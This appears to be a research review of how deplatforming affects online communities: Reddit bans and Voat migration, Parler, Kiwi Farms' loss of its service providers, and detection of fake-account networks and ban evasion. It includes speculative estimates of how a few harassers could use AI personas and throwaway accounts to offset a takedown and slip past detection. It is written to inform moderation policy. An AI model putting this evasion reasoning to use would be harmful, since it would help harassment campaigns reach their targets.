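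| What members did after the ban | r/GreatAwakening | r/fatpeoplehate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 29% | 65% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 22% | 16% |

These figures are rough. Monti and colleagues assumed that all new users above the usual number who joined the corresponding Voat forum in those six months had come from the banned subreddit. They then used people with the same username on both sites to estimate how many of these migrants had left Reddit. They report that the contrast between the two communities holds when they change the period or the definition of a member.

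The QAnon believers also rebuilt more of their old connections. The researchers counted two people as connected if they commented on the same post. Among members with matching usernames, 16.7% of the connections in r/GreatAwakening reappeared on Voat, compared with 9.4% for r/fatpeoplehate. Some pairs would meet again by chance in a small forum, so the researchers shuffled the members among the posts 10,000 times to estimate how much overlap chance would produce. The r/GreatAwakening figure was far above the range expected by chance, while the r/fatpeoplehate figure was within it.

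Monti and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory gives people shared knowledge to preserve and a reason to keep working on it together, whereas ridiculing overweight people does not. The difference may also reflect changes in Voat, which was tiny in 2015 but already had several QAnon forums by 2018. Two communities are too few to separate these explanations. The dataset by Cerulli and colleagues includes migrations from Reddit to Voat with matched usernames, which may allow a test across more communities.

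Most migrants from both communities were less active on Voat than they had been on Reddit, but the most active 1% of the QAnon migrants posted more. The share of comments classified as toxic rose from 28% to 36% for the matched QAnon believers and from 25% to 35% for the matched members of r/fatpeoplehate. The classifier also counted obscene language that wasn't aimed at anyone, which people may use more freely where no one removes it.

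The evidence is mixed on whether a clean break with the mainstream radicalized people. Among QAnon believers, the toxic share rose more for those who left Reddit (10.3 points) than for those who stayed (7.5 points). In r/fatpeoplehate, it rose less for those who left (5.2 points) than for those who kept using Reddit as well (10.5 points).

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence for selection. It used people's behaviour on Reddit before the ban to predict who would post on the new site. In both r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate, members who wrote in a more toxic or emotional way were more likely to move, while those with a wide range of interests on Reddit were less likely to. For r/The_Donald, a 20% higher toxicity score was associated with an 8% higher probability of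 posting on thedonald.win. Contact with members who had moved before the ban made no significant difference to whether members moved. The study misses anyone who changed their username, but that seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

### What happened to Voat's ordinary forums

Many people used Voat to talk about games or share funny pictures. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) compares six such forums with the Reddit forums of the same names over Voat's whole life. The average toxicity score in the six Voat forums rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.25 in 2018, then levelled off. The score on /v/funny, the largest, rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.25, while r/funny stayed near 0.13. Over the whole period, /v/technology was barely more toxic than r/technology.

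The researchers mapped who replied to whose posts each month to see whether newcomers had taken over the leading positions. They counted a user as a "hub" if they had enough connections to rank in the top tenth of established users. In most months, fewer than 5% of newcomers met this threshold, with a median of 3.3%. Newcomers and established users replied to each other less and less until August 2018, but began to mix again after the QAnon ban.

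Tomašević and colleagues interpret this as a "hostile takeover" by volume, in which newcomers ignored the existing core users and talked among themselves. A "toxic equilibrium" followed, with later arrivals joining forums that were already abusive. The researchers suggest that a receiving site should limit posting by new accounts soon after a ban, because acting against prominent offenders would miss most newcomers.

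Newcomers were less central than established users. Only 3.3% of them were hubs, compared with about 10% of established users, a share set by the definition of a hub. But newcomers made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. If they were 70% of the people in the network, they would still have made up more than 40% of its hubs.

The evidence that Reddit's bans caused the rise in toxicity is also fairly weak. Tomašević and colleagues count as a newcomer anyone who first posted in a forum since the latest of four large Reddit bans, a period that could last nearly two years, and they cannot tell which newcomers came from a banned community. Toxicity rose gradually rather than jumping at any particular ban, and the estimated turning points are scattered between 2015 and 2020. Polite users may have left, or Voat's reputation may have attracted abusive people who had never belonged to a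 banned forum. The researchers therefore present their results as descriptive. Because they compare whole forums, the rise could reflect selection, changes in individuals or looser rules.

### Talk about moving is a poor measure of movement

Searching for messages in which people announce that they are moving takes less work than following individuals between sites, but it was inaccurate on Voat. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) used software to search Voat posts and comments for phrases about Reddit refugees or moving from Reddit to Voat. A human coder then checked a sample of 609. After adjustment for how Ahmed drew the sample, only 20% of the messages that the software flagged were about moving, and the software found only 13% of all the messages about moving.

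Even perfect detection of messages about migration would not make their share a reliable measure of it, because people who have moved mostly talk about whatever first brought them together. In the 90 days before Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, the corresponding forum on Voat had 180 posts and comments. In the next 90 days it had 46,750. The share about migration, as judged by the human coder, fell from 3.81% to 0.56%, although the number of such messages rose from about seven to about 260. Anyone who tracked only the share would have concluded that interest in moving had collapsed just as the forum was filling up.

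For r/GreatAwakening, activity on Voat rose almost tenfold, while talk of migration showed no clear change. The estimates depend on a single coder, and the r/fatpeoplehate figure is sensitive to a few messages that the coder found ambiguous. Ahmed also did not match usernames, so the surges in activity do not prove that particular people migrated.

The same caution applies to work on the removals of January 2021. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, tracked mentions of alternative sites and links to them on Twitter. Links to Parler, a network popular with Trump supporters, rose sharply, then almost stopped when the site went offline. Interest in Gab stayed above its earlier level, and hate speech on Gab became much more common. Buntain and colleagues do not claim that the removals caused this. Gab had also gained many users,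 so selection alone might explain the increase.

### When a whole site shuts down

Parler went offline on 11 January 2021 because Amazon stopped hosting it, and returned with another host on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* examines this period using panels run by the research company Nielsen. The 112,705 panel members had agreed to let software record the websites and apps they visited, so the data include people who read without posting, whom almost all the other migration studies miss.

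The main analysis covers 996 of these people. It uses difference-in-differences to compare 344 who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but had spent little or no time on Parler. On phones, the shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user would visit Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised the chance that they would visit another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, by 15.9 points. On desktop computers, the fall was 7.4 points and the rise was 10.9. Total activity across all fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly.

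This result is good evidence that closing one site among many does not cut its users off from similar material. It is weaker evidence that the net effect was zero, because a sample of 344 people could miss a moderate rise or fall. The comparison group also used the sites that Parler's users moved to. If Gab became livelier and the comparison group visited it more often as a result, the study would understate how much Parler's users increased their activity. The researchers measured visits, not posts, so the result does not show whether anybody became more abusive.

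MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images and videos of real people made with AI, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such material a federal crime. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied subsequent deepfake posting on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and on two other sites they do not name. For each site, they used the volume of other pornography to estimate how many deepfakes people would have posted without the closure and the new law.

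Deepfake posts and requests rose above that estimate on the three sites and stayed there. On one of the unnamed sites the increase began before either event, and AI tools were improving throughout, so some of the growth may have been unrelated to MrDeepfakes. At a minimum, the closure did not reduce activity on the other sites. MrDeepfakes was also less dominant than its notoriety suggested. An earlier study counted 1,880 people who posted media there, while each of the two unnamed sites had more than 10,000 in its relevant sections.

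### Spillover back to Reddit

Some migrants keep posting on Reddit, so researchers can look for changes in individuals there without the new sites' looser rules affecting the comparison. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* for r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender women. They found 1,478 people who posted both on Reddit and on their community's new site after the ban. They paired each with a member who had behaved similarly before the ban but afterwards posted only on Reddit, and compared what the two groups wrote on Reddit.

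People active on both sites became more toxic on Reddit than the users they were paired with. The extra increase was 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. The gap was small for about eight weeks and then widened faster. This matches the timing of the moves, since 84% of the people active on both sites first posted on the new one between the eighth and twelfth weeks. For r/The_Donald, the effect was also larger among people who did more of their posting on the new site.

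This is the best evidence for individual change, but it cannot establish that joining thedonald.win caused the change, because people chose whether to join. Someone who was growing angrier in the spring of 2020 might have both joined the site and become ruder on Reddit, without one causing the other. Pairing people by their earlier behaviour cannot rule this out, because the anger came later. In the same study, toxicity also rose after the bans among people who stayed on Reddit, whereas Cima and colleagues found a slight fall after the Great Ban. A likely reason is that Russo and colleagues chose stayers who resembled the migrants, and the migrants were more committed than the average member.

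*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that the toxicity of Parler's existing users fell after the site tightened its guidelines. If the same people become less abusive under stricter rules, some of the extra abuse on unmoderated sites probably occurs just because it is allowed. Some of Parler's users also moved to other fringe sites, where their behaviour may not have improved.

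At the scale of whole platforms, selection again seems to matter more than change in individual users. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, estimated users' politics from the news they shared around the 2020 and 2024 American elections. Twitter's users in 2020 resembled the combined users of Twitter and Bluesky in 2024, as if one population had split between two sites. People who stayed on a platform through both elections changed little on average. The study concerns political leaning, not abuse, but it shows how different two sites can become without much change in their individual users.

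Selection has the strongest support of the three explanations. Looser rules are a plausible explanation whenever a community moves to a less moderated site. The evidence for lasting change in individuals comes mainly from r/The_Donald, during an election year with an unusual amount of political conflict.

### AI personas and the people who run them

An AI persona has no opinions that a ban could make more extreme, and it does not need a site where it feels welcome. The research on radicalization is therefore of little use for understanding the personas, but it may apply to their operators.

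Operators could use sites like these to choose targets, exchange instructions for language models and find recruits. The deepfake forums already work somewhat like this. On 4chan's request board, people who lack the skill or tools to make images ask strangers to do it. A similar forum could supply abusive personas as easily as abusive pictures, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give little reason to think that closing one such forum would stop the supply.

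Automation makes the fall in membership after a migration less reassuring. When a thousand people each sent a few hostile messages, losing 65% of them removed much of the community's capacity for harassment. But if each of the remaining 350 ran 50 personas, they could send far more abuse than the original thousand. The people who follow a community to a new site are also the ones most likely to make that effort. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend banning communities early, before they have enough members to sustain their own site. That is still sensible advice, but a group that needs only a few operators can reach a dangerous size much sooner.

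Fringe sites are of limited use to harassers because the people they target are usually elsewhere. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), a study of people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, suggests that interacting with opponents may be part of Twitter's appeal to far-right users. A harasser who moves to Gettr after a Twitter ban loses access to those opponents unless they evade the ban. But an operator of AI personas can plan a campaign on a fringe site and send the personas to whichever platform the target uses.

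Russo and colleagues propose that Reddit discourage people from being active on both sites, for example by making their posts less visible. Reddit would first have to identify them. Researchers could match usernames because many migrants wanted their old friends to recognise them, and thedonald.win even let people reserve their Reddit names. An operator of AI personas has no reason to give them names that anyone could trace to incels.co, so a study that relied on matching names would record no spillover.

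Operators may also avoid public forums. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved together to open websites, partly because scattered private channels would have been much harder to study. Users of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms moved to Telegram when their site went down, and people who run fake accounts have an even stronger reason to talk privately.

The findings on Voat's ordinary forums may also apply to personas. If many unremarkable newcomers can change how people talk in a forum, an operator could try to do the same with personas, without waiting for a ban to send real people there. Limits on posting by new accounts would slow personas as much as people, unless the operator had opened the accounts months earlier.

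## Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum cut off by its service providers

Reddit could close r/fatpeoplehate immediately because it ran the servers. A community with its own website can keep a copy of everything and start again elsewhere, but it still needs other companies to stay online. *Bad Gateway*, Squire's study of extremist websites for the Anti-Defamation League, sorts these companies into three groups. Registrars supply the domain name that visitors type in. Hosting companies store the site's files. Security companies protect the site from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood it with fake traffic until real visitors cannot get through. The site also needs internet carriers, which pass traffic from one network to another.

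In 2022, companies at most of these levels stopped serving Kiwi Farms, the largest and longest-running harassment forum. Its members ridicule individuals, many of them transgender, autistic or disabled, and publish their addresses and other personal details. Some of their targets have killed themselves. Vu and colleagues say this was probably the most extensive disruption the industry had attempted.

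Earlier attempts to cut off the forum had not reduced its overall activity. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal dropped it in 2016, and the company that made its software revoked the licence in 2021. Its registrar, DreamHost, also dropped it that July, but the forum stayed online because DreamHost gave it 14 days to find another registrar.

### The disruption of 2022

On 5 August 2022, a forum member sent police in London, Ontario, a false report that a transgender activist had committed murders and was planning more. This tactic, called swatting, is meant to send an armed SWAT team to the victim's home. Harassers then tracked and threatened the activist and her family. On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign, #dropkiwifarms, to press companies to stop serving the forum. Its main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum from DDoS attacks.

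A large DDoS attack the next day cut posting by about 35%, but the forum recovered within a day. A few days later some internet providers began discarding its traffic, which silenced it for two days. Cloudflare at first resisted dropping the forum, arguing on 31 August that cutting off customers over their content would set a bad precedent and that it would rather act on a court order. Three days later it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "immediate threat to human life" and saying that the legal process was too slow.

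Posting fell by only about 20%, because the forum was still available at a Russian address protected by DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare. DDoS-Guard withdrew on 5 September, and hCaptcha, which supplies tests to tell human visitors from bots, withdrew a day later. DiamWall, the forum's third DDoS protection company, left on 15 September, and the provider of the forum's ".top" domain stopped serving it too. The forum was offline from 19 to 26 September, even on the dark web, which people can reach only with special browsers.

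Kiwi Farms came back on 27 September and ran steadily for almost a month. On 23 October the carrier Zayo blocked it, and others, including Lumen, Arelion and GTT, sometimes refused its traffic. All four are Tier-1 networks, the roughly 15 carriers at the top of the internet's hierarchy. The forum was down for another week, then returned on 30 October by sending its traffic through other carriers. By then its owner, Joshua Moon, had built his own DDoS filter and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded.

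### What the forum lost

Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum for years and had nearly all of its public posts from January 2013 to the end of 2022, a total of 10.1 million posts by 59,160 people. They also collected 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They used web traffic estimates from the company Similarweb, which they checked against 19 million visits to their own servers. The estimates were too low but followed the trend well, with a correlation of 0.83.

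Cloudflare's decision at first brought the forum publicity. Google searches for it rose sevenfold and visits to its web addresses rose by at least half, but only for a few days. Once the forum was stable again, posts, active users and traffic were all at about half their earlier levels. The study has no formal comparison group, but posting on Lolcow Farm, a similar forum, hardly changed, so a general loss of interest in such forums probably doesn't explain the fall.

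During the outages, members talked on Telegram. At times in October and November, Telegram messages and forum posts together outnumbered the forum's posts before the disruption. So members had not dispersed, though they didn't necessarily have more to say, since chat messages tend to be shorter than forum posts. They went back to the forum as soon as it reopened.

Vu and colleagues divided members into a core (the 9% who had written about 80% of the posts) and casual members (everyone else).

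| Group | Members before | Posted after 3 September 2022 | Average earlier posts by those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5,159 | 2,529 (49%) | 1,800 |
| Casual | 52,430 | 6,915 (13%) | 81 |
| Newcomers | – | 1,488 | – |

From these figures they conclude that about 87% of casual members left while half the core stayed. The 87% is a misleading estimate of the disruption's effect because it counts casual members who posted at any time since 2013. The core and casual groups, plus the 1,571 usernames that first appeared after the disruption, add up to exactly 59,160, the total number of users who ever posted on the forum. Many casual members had probably left years before Cloudflare acted. The share of active casual members who left in 2022 must be smaller than 87%, but the study doesn't report it. The same problem affects the figure for the core, though probably less, because core members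 tended to stay for years.

The forum shrank because people left, and those who stayed posted nearly as often as before. Core members went from about 3.5 posts a day to 3, and casual members remained at about 2.

Some newcomers replaced them. Of the 1,571 new usernames, the researchers attributed 83 to returning members because they closely resembled unusual old usernames, and counted the rest as new people. For about two weeks, newcomers' toxicity scores rose to roughly 2 to 2.5 times the usual level, well above those of older members, then fell to the same level as everyone else's. Older members' scores rose by 30% to 50% just after the Twitter campaign began, but the rise ended within days. Average scores were low throughout, since most posts on the forum are not abusive in themselves. A few hundred of the newcomers could be old members with entirely new names, but the brief rise in hostility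 more likely came from people attracted by the publicity.

The campaigners lost interest faster than the forum's members did. Daily tweets using #dropkiwifarms peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August, fell below 100 within a few weeks, and were close to zero two weeks after that. The activist tweeted that Kiwi Farms was dead and she was moving on, and the forum's return did not revive the campaign.

### Why other sites fared worse

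Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off an active community is unlikely to work well unless someone arrests, legally restrains or otherwise deters the people who maintain it. Moon had backups, technical skill and a strong reason to continue, and no company or campaigner had a similar reason to keep going for months. While companies withdrew one after another, the forum's operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly about where to find the site and when it would be back.

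Squire, who works at the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, is more optimistic. She used two daily rankings of the million most popular websites to track three extremist websites and a video streamer after they lost services. Cisco's Umbrella ranking is based on how often computers look up a site's address, while Alexa's relied mainly on data from people who had installed its browser extension.

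The Daily Stormer is a neo-Nazi blog whose owner, Andrew Anglin, sends his readers to harass individuals. It lost its domain after the white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. Other registrars then refused or dropped it, and the site changed its address about 16 times. By November 2017, its ranking on Umbrella had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level, but Alexa ranked the next few addresses almost as high as the original. The two rankings differ on the effect of the first cancellations, but both show the site struggling by early 2020, after about a dozen moves.

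The forum 8chan is a useful comparison because it lost its domain twice. In 2015 its registrar let it redirect visitors to a new address, and it recovered in less than a month. In 2019, after three mass shooters posted manifestos there, it lost its domain and DDoS protection and could not redirect visitors. It came back three months later as 8kun but never regained its old ranking. Users of thedonald.win had time to prepare a successor in January 2021, and the small drop in ranking disappeared within six months.

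Squire concludes that removal works best when it is sudden and persistent and involves several suppliers at once. Kiwi Farms' suppliers withdrew over seven weeks instead, which gave Moon time to replace each one, and the pressure eased once the site had gone down. If companies had kept up the pressure for years, as they did with the Daily Stormer, the forum might have faded too.

That is plausible, but the rankings are weak evidence for it. They measure a site's popularity relative to other sites, so a halved ranking doesn't mean half the visits. Squire also has no comparison group, and interest in a blog can fade for other reasons. The Daily Stormer also lost one of its addresses in 2022 because nobody had paid for the registration, and Moon seems less likely to make that mistake.

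How well deplatforming works also depends on how much the content costs to host. Nicholas Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer, had to pay for his own video service after YouTube and a smaller site banned him, and his nightly audience fell from tens of thousands to thousands. Video uses a lot of bandwidth, while text is cheap to store and send. A forum made mostly of text can survive on a budget that would not support a streaming service, so a harassment campaign made of short messages may be harder to stop by raising its costs.

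### The law and the forum's owner since 2022

The law may not be able to stop the forum's maintainer, Moon. He publicly denounces swatting and other blatant crimes, and Vu and colleagues think this may leave prosecutors without a case. They were also sceptical of the British law that became the Online Safety Act, under which the regulator Ofcom can seek court orders against a site's suppliers. Ofcom would have to assess each step and then return to court for the next, so a response that took companies hours would take months.

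Kiwi Farms blocked visitors from Britain, and Ofcom says it then suspended its inquiry, according to *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Katten. In August 2025, Kiwi Farms and the forum 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it enforcing the UK's Online Safety Act against them. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity.

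Losing the case may have done the forums little harm. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, their lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes the judge as observing that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Byrne is not neutral, but Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that October that the regulator would at some point have to accept that it could not recover a fine. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, cites a report of the same hearing that said companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the Act since March 2025. Three of the sites that had not paid were still running unchanged.

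Blocking British visitors does little to protect a British target. It keeps out readers in Britain who don't disguise their location, but members elsewhere can still publish a British person's address and organise against them.

Private lawsuits have also had mixed results. In October 2023 an Australian court ordered a company to pay A$445,000 to Liz Fong-Jones, a software engineer whom the forum had targeted. She had accused the company of helping to keep the forum online, and it did not defend the case. Courts have found Anglin liable for millions of dollars over his harassment campaigns, but according to Squire, he had paid nothing and nobody knew where he was.

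The forum's technical state is harder to establish. It had more attacks and outages after 2022, but its activity, which had halved, returned at some point to its level before the disruption. It ran mainly on the dark web from May to July 2023, then returned to the ordinary web with its own DDoS protection, which was unreliable at first. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates for dark web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificate. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued such certificates.

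There seem to be no published measurements of the forum's activity since July 2023. In 2025 the forum was well enough established to sue a foreign regulator in an American court, and it told the court that it had no infrastructure abroad. Companies in the United States could therefore still disrupt it.

### Posts on the forum and attacks on people

Even while it lasted, the halving was a poor measure of containment. Posts on Kiwi Farms are mostly conversations about targets, and much of the harm happens elsewhere, through phone calls, emails, messages on social media and false reports to the police. Vu and colleagues say they had no data, such as complaints or police reports, on real-world harassment and could not tell whether the disruption reduced it.

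How closely the number of posts is related to harm depends on the kind of attack. Swatting takes one person, so a forum that loses half its members may be nearly as dangerous if the people willing to do it stay. A barrage of hostile messages probably depends more on numbers. Halving the traffic should have reduced the harm from published addresses, but the forum returned with its archive intact. Between Cloudflare's withdrawal and the end of 2022, the site was completely offline for 15 of 120 days, and on the other 105 a determined visitor could usually look up a target's details.

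A short outage could still matter in an emergency, when members are looking for a particular person and sharing what they find. Cloudflare gave that reason for acting. But the forum did not go completely offline until 16 days after Cloudflare's decision, and by then its members had been using Telegram for three weeks.

### Replacing casual members with AI

The forum's casual members wrote only about a fifth of its posts, so losing all of them would not have halved its output. They may have mattered more to the harassment itself, because a platform has to ban a crowd's many accounts one at a time, and a crowd's messages look like public opinion. A crowd can also search quickly. While the activist was hiding in August 2022, forum users identified her hotel from the bedsheets in a photograph of her cat, then had pizzas delivered to her there.

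AI could do some of this work for the remaining members. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who together send a target 1,000 hostile messages a day, split between core and casual members as posts are on Kiwi Farms. The 90 core members send 800 and the 910 casual members send 200. After a disruption with the survival rates in the table, about 45 core and 120 casual members remain, and they send roughly 425 messages a day.

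To make up the missing 575 messages a day, each of the 45 core members would have to send about 13 more, which is trivial with a language model. If each account lasted three messages, as in the attacks on Vicky Xu, the group would need about 190 new accounts a day, or about four per core member. Accounts would then be the main expense of recovering from the takedown.

The example assumes that hostile messages are divided the same way as forum posts, but nobody has measured whether they are. Its survival rates also overstate the losses, so the real gap could be smaller. Either way, a few dozen committed members could close the gap.

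The data give only limited support to the objection that the core members might get bored and stop if the casual readers left. The reasoning is that harassers want company. Kiwi Farms members publish what they find to amuse each other, and AI personas are a poor audience. About half the core did disappear, although some had probably left before 2022. Those who stayed posted nearly as often as before, despite a much smaller audience.

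Core members may also not want to run fake accounts, because people who enjoy finding out where someone lives and showing off the result may not enjoy managing software. The study's data can't be used to settle this, because they end in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. But the prediction is about what a small group could now do, so a few willing members would be enough to make it true.

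Replacing people with personas has a disadvantage for the harassers. When a thousand strangers each send a rude message, many of them break no rule on coordination, and a platform may hesitate to ban them all. One person running four new accounts a day is engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which platforms already prohibit. The accounts may also share a network address, a payment method or a pattern of activity that a real crowd would not. A platform that looked for such links could more easily justify removing these accounts than those of a thousand strangers.

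The registrars, hosts and carriers that disrupted Kiwi Farms would have little role in containing an AI-run harassment campaign. A public forum has to be easy to find, and it relies on companies that can refuse to serve it. Someone who runs personas from a home computer needs no domain name or protection from DDoS attacks. Pressure on infrastructure companies could still disrupt the places where committed harassers meet, but 45 people can easily move to a private chat.

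Vu and colleagues' conclusion about maintainers applies even more strongly to AI personas. A forum can outlive its owner if someone else has a backup, whereas arresting the only operator of 500 personas would probably stop all of them. But the police would have to identify that operator, who has strong reasons to stay anonymous. Moon runs Kiwi Farms under his own name, yet the law had still not stopped him four years after the disruption.

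## Takedowns of fake-account networks and how often they return

Cutting off a website has little effect on an operator whose accounts are all on someone else's platform. The platform has to find and remove the accounts, usually more than once. Most of the evidence on repeated removal concerns propagandists, spammers and vandals, not harassers, but it still covers what an operator of AI personas would face, including how soon accounts return, how long they last and whether anyone sees them.

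### How platforms find a network

Platforms look for things that unconnected people would be unlikely to share, such as an internet address, a device or a phone number. Only the platform can see most of these details. They can also mislead, because two people in the same place may have similar internet addresses, as Niverthi and colleagues point out in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*. Timing is another clue, for instance when dozens of accounts open on the same day and then post about the same person.

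Outside researchers rely mostly on repeated content. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched about 4.5 million tweets from late 2023, which came from 1.5 million accounts. They recorded whom each account had reposted and which hashtags, links, words and images it had used. Their method then had four steps:

1. They dropped items that fewer than five accounts had used, and accounts with fewer than five different items.
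2. They scored how similar each pair of accounts was, giving rare items more weight than common ones.
3. They kept the most similar 1 in 100,000 pairs and treated accounts linked through these pairs as a group.
4. They discarded groups with fewer than six accounts.

This left 11 groups with a total of 541 accounts. Each group stood out because its members either reposted the same accounts or used the same wording. Several may have been campaigning openly. For example, the members of one group had all pasted a ceasefire appeal from a Quaker lobbying organisation. Elmas and colleagues warn that coordination alone does not prove deception.

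The first step matters for harassment because an account that posts three times and disappears is unlikely to share five different links or repost five different people. The method could catch such an account only by its wording, which a language model can easily vary.

### What a count of removed accounts leaves out

Platforms usually report how many accounts they removed, but that number can rise because the platform works faster or because the network has grown. Suppose an operator keeps 100 accounts running by replacing each one that is removed, and each account lasts ten days. The platform then removes ten accounts a day. If it starts removing accounts after five days instead of ten, removals rise to 20 a day. The target receives as much abuse as before, though the operator needs twice as many new accounts. Removals also rise to 20 a day if the platform's speed stays the same and the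 operator doubles the network to 200 accounts, but then the abuse doubles.

Takedown counts don't reliably show how often networks return. Google removed about 3,700 China-linked channels in October 2025 and 6,280 in December, which the Odessa Journal took as evidence that Chinese operations recover very quickly. But Google may have become better at finding them. Twitter suspended 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017, 20% fewer than in the previous six months, either because fewer terrorists were trying or because Twitter was missing more of them. Three quarters of the suspended accounts had never tweeted, so their owners lost little.

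Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 "assets" belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself. This shows that both Meta and the organisation persisted, but not how many people the organisation reached in the meantime.

A test with a known number of fakes gives a more useful result because it measures the share a platform removes, which doesn't rise just because the platform faces more fakes. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, bought fake engagement for posts it had created for the test, then checked how much of it the platforms removed. X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions that the researchers had identified, and the other platforms removed a much smaller share.

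For a network that keeps coming back, three measures would be more informative than the number of removals: how long the operator takes to return, how long the replacement accounts last, and how many people each replacement reaches or, for harassment, how many messages it delivers to the target. Few studies report these measures, probably because they all require establishing that a new account belongs to the same operator as an old one.

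### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

Twitter's campaign against Islamic State (IS) supporters is one of the few cases where researchers tracked returning users. The company said that between August 2015 and the end of 2017 it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism.

For *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, Berger and Perez (2016) monitored a list of English-speaking supporters' accounts, which one supporter had compiled to help the others find each other. Over four weeks in August and September 2015, about 1.8% of the listed accounts disappeared each day. At a constant rate, an account would last about 55 days on average. The true average must be lower, because the researchers checked the list at most once a day and missed accounts that appeared and disappeared between checks.

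Berger and Perez examined the four users who had returned most often under the same display name. Their new accounts rarely regained the followers of the old ones, even when Twitter left them alone for several days. Supporters could easily obtain accounts by taking over abandoned ones or creating them in bulk, and one self-described hacker claimed to have more than 52,000 to give away. A guide for returning users advised them to concentrate on recovering their followers, since opening an account was the easy part.

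Four users are a small sample, and it would not include anyone who returned successfully under a different name. Some of the four may also have kept quiet to avoid another suspension. But *The Deplatforming Debate* (Amarasingam, 2021) cites similar evidence from an earlier study of IS supporters, in which Twitter suspended accounts faster than new ones appeared.

By 2017, Twitter was putting much more pressure on IS accounts. *Disrupting Daesh*, by Maura Conway and colleagues, compares 722 accounts that supported IS with 451 that supported other jihadist groups. Twitter suspended more than a quarter of the IS accounts within five days of their creation, but fewer than 1% of the others. After 70 days, it had suspended about 65% of the IS accounts and under 20% of the others. The median IS account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in a study of similar accounts from 2014.

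IS was also losing territory by then and may have lost supporters as a result. The territorial losses probably don't explain the whole decline, since the accounts supporting other groups had 13 times as many followers as the IS accounts. But those groups' own successes and failures may also have affected their followings, and the researchers did not choose a representative sample of the groups' supporters. *Digital Decay?*, which covers 1,782 English-language accounts from February 2016 to May 2017, describes the decline as complex and nonlinear.

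On 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts that sent a total of 842 tweets linking to that day's official IS propaganda. Fifty of the accounts appeared to be throwaways. Supporters had created them that evening, and they had no followers. About half of these were gone by one o'clock the next afternoon, and three quarters by midnight. By then, supporters had created a similar number of new accounts to distribute the next day's material.

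Twitter had therefore broken up the IS community without stopping its daily broadcasts. A barrage of abuse is more like the broadcasts than the community, because a harasser who can open 50 accounts every evening and use them until the following afternoon does not need a community on the platform.

### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

Niverthi and colleagues measured how quickly banned users return, using Wikipedia's records of people whom moderators had caught running several accounts. They identified 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened a new account and moderators banned that one too. Half of the replacements appeared within about five days. They lasted a median of three and a half days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the original accounts. The number of edits fell less sharply than the accounts' lifetime because returning users worked faster.

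Nearly a third of the replacement accounts lasted longer than the accounts they replaced. The owners of these longer-lasting accounts swore less than before and chose names less similar to their old ones than other evaders did, but they were slightly more likely than other evaders to return to the same pages.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise evaders after three edits, by comparing their writing style and the pages they edited with those of banned accounts. Given one evader and one ordinary newcomer, it would rank the evader as more suspicious about 85% of the time. That would help a moderator decide whom to investigate, but it isn't accurate enough for automatic bans. If 1% of newcomers were evaders, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag about 12 innocent people for every evader it caught.

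These lifetimes are probably underestimates, because the data include only people whom moderators caught. According to Reddit figures that Niverthi and colleagues cite, moderators there identify just 10% of evaders. The five-day gap may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI personas return. Some people hesitate before coming back or need time to get over their annoyance, but an operator can have spare accounts ready before the first ban.

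### Spamouflage and Doppelganger

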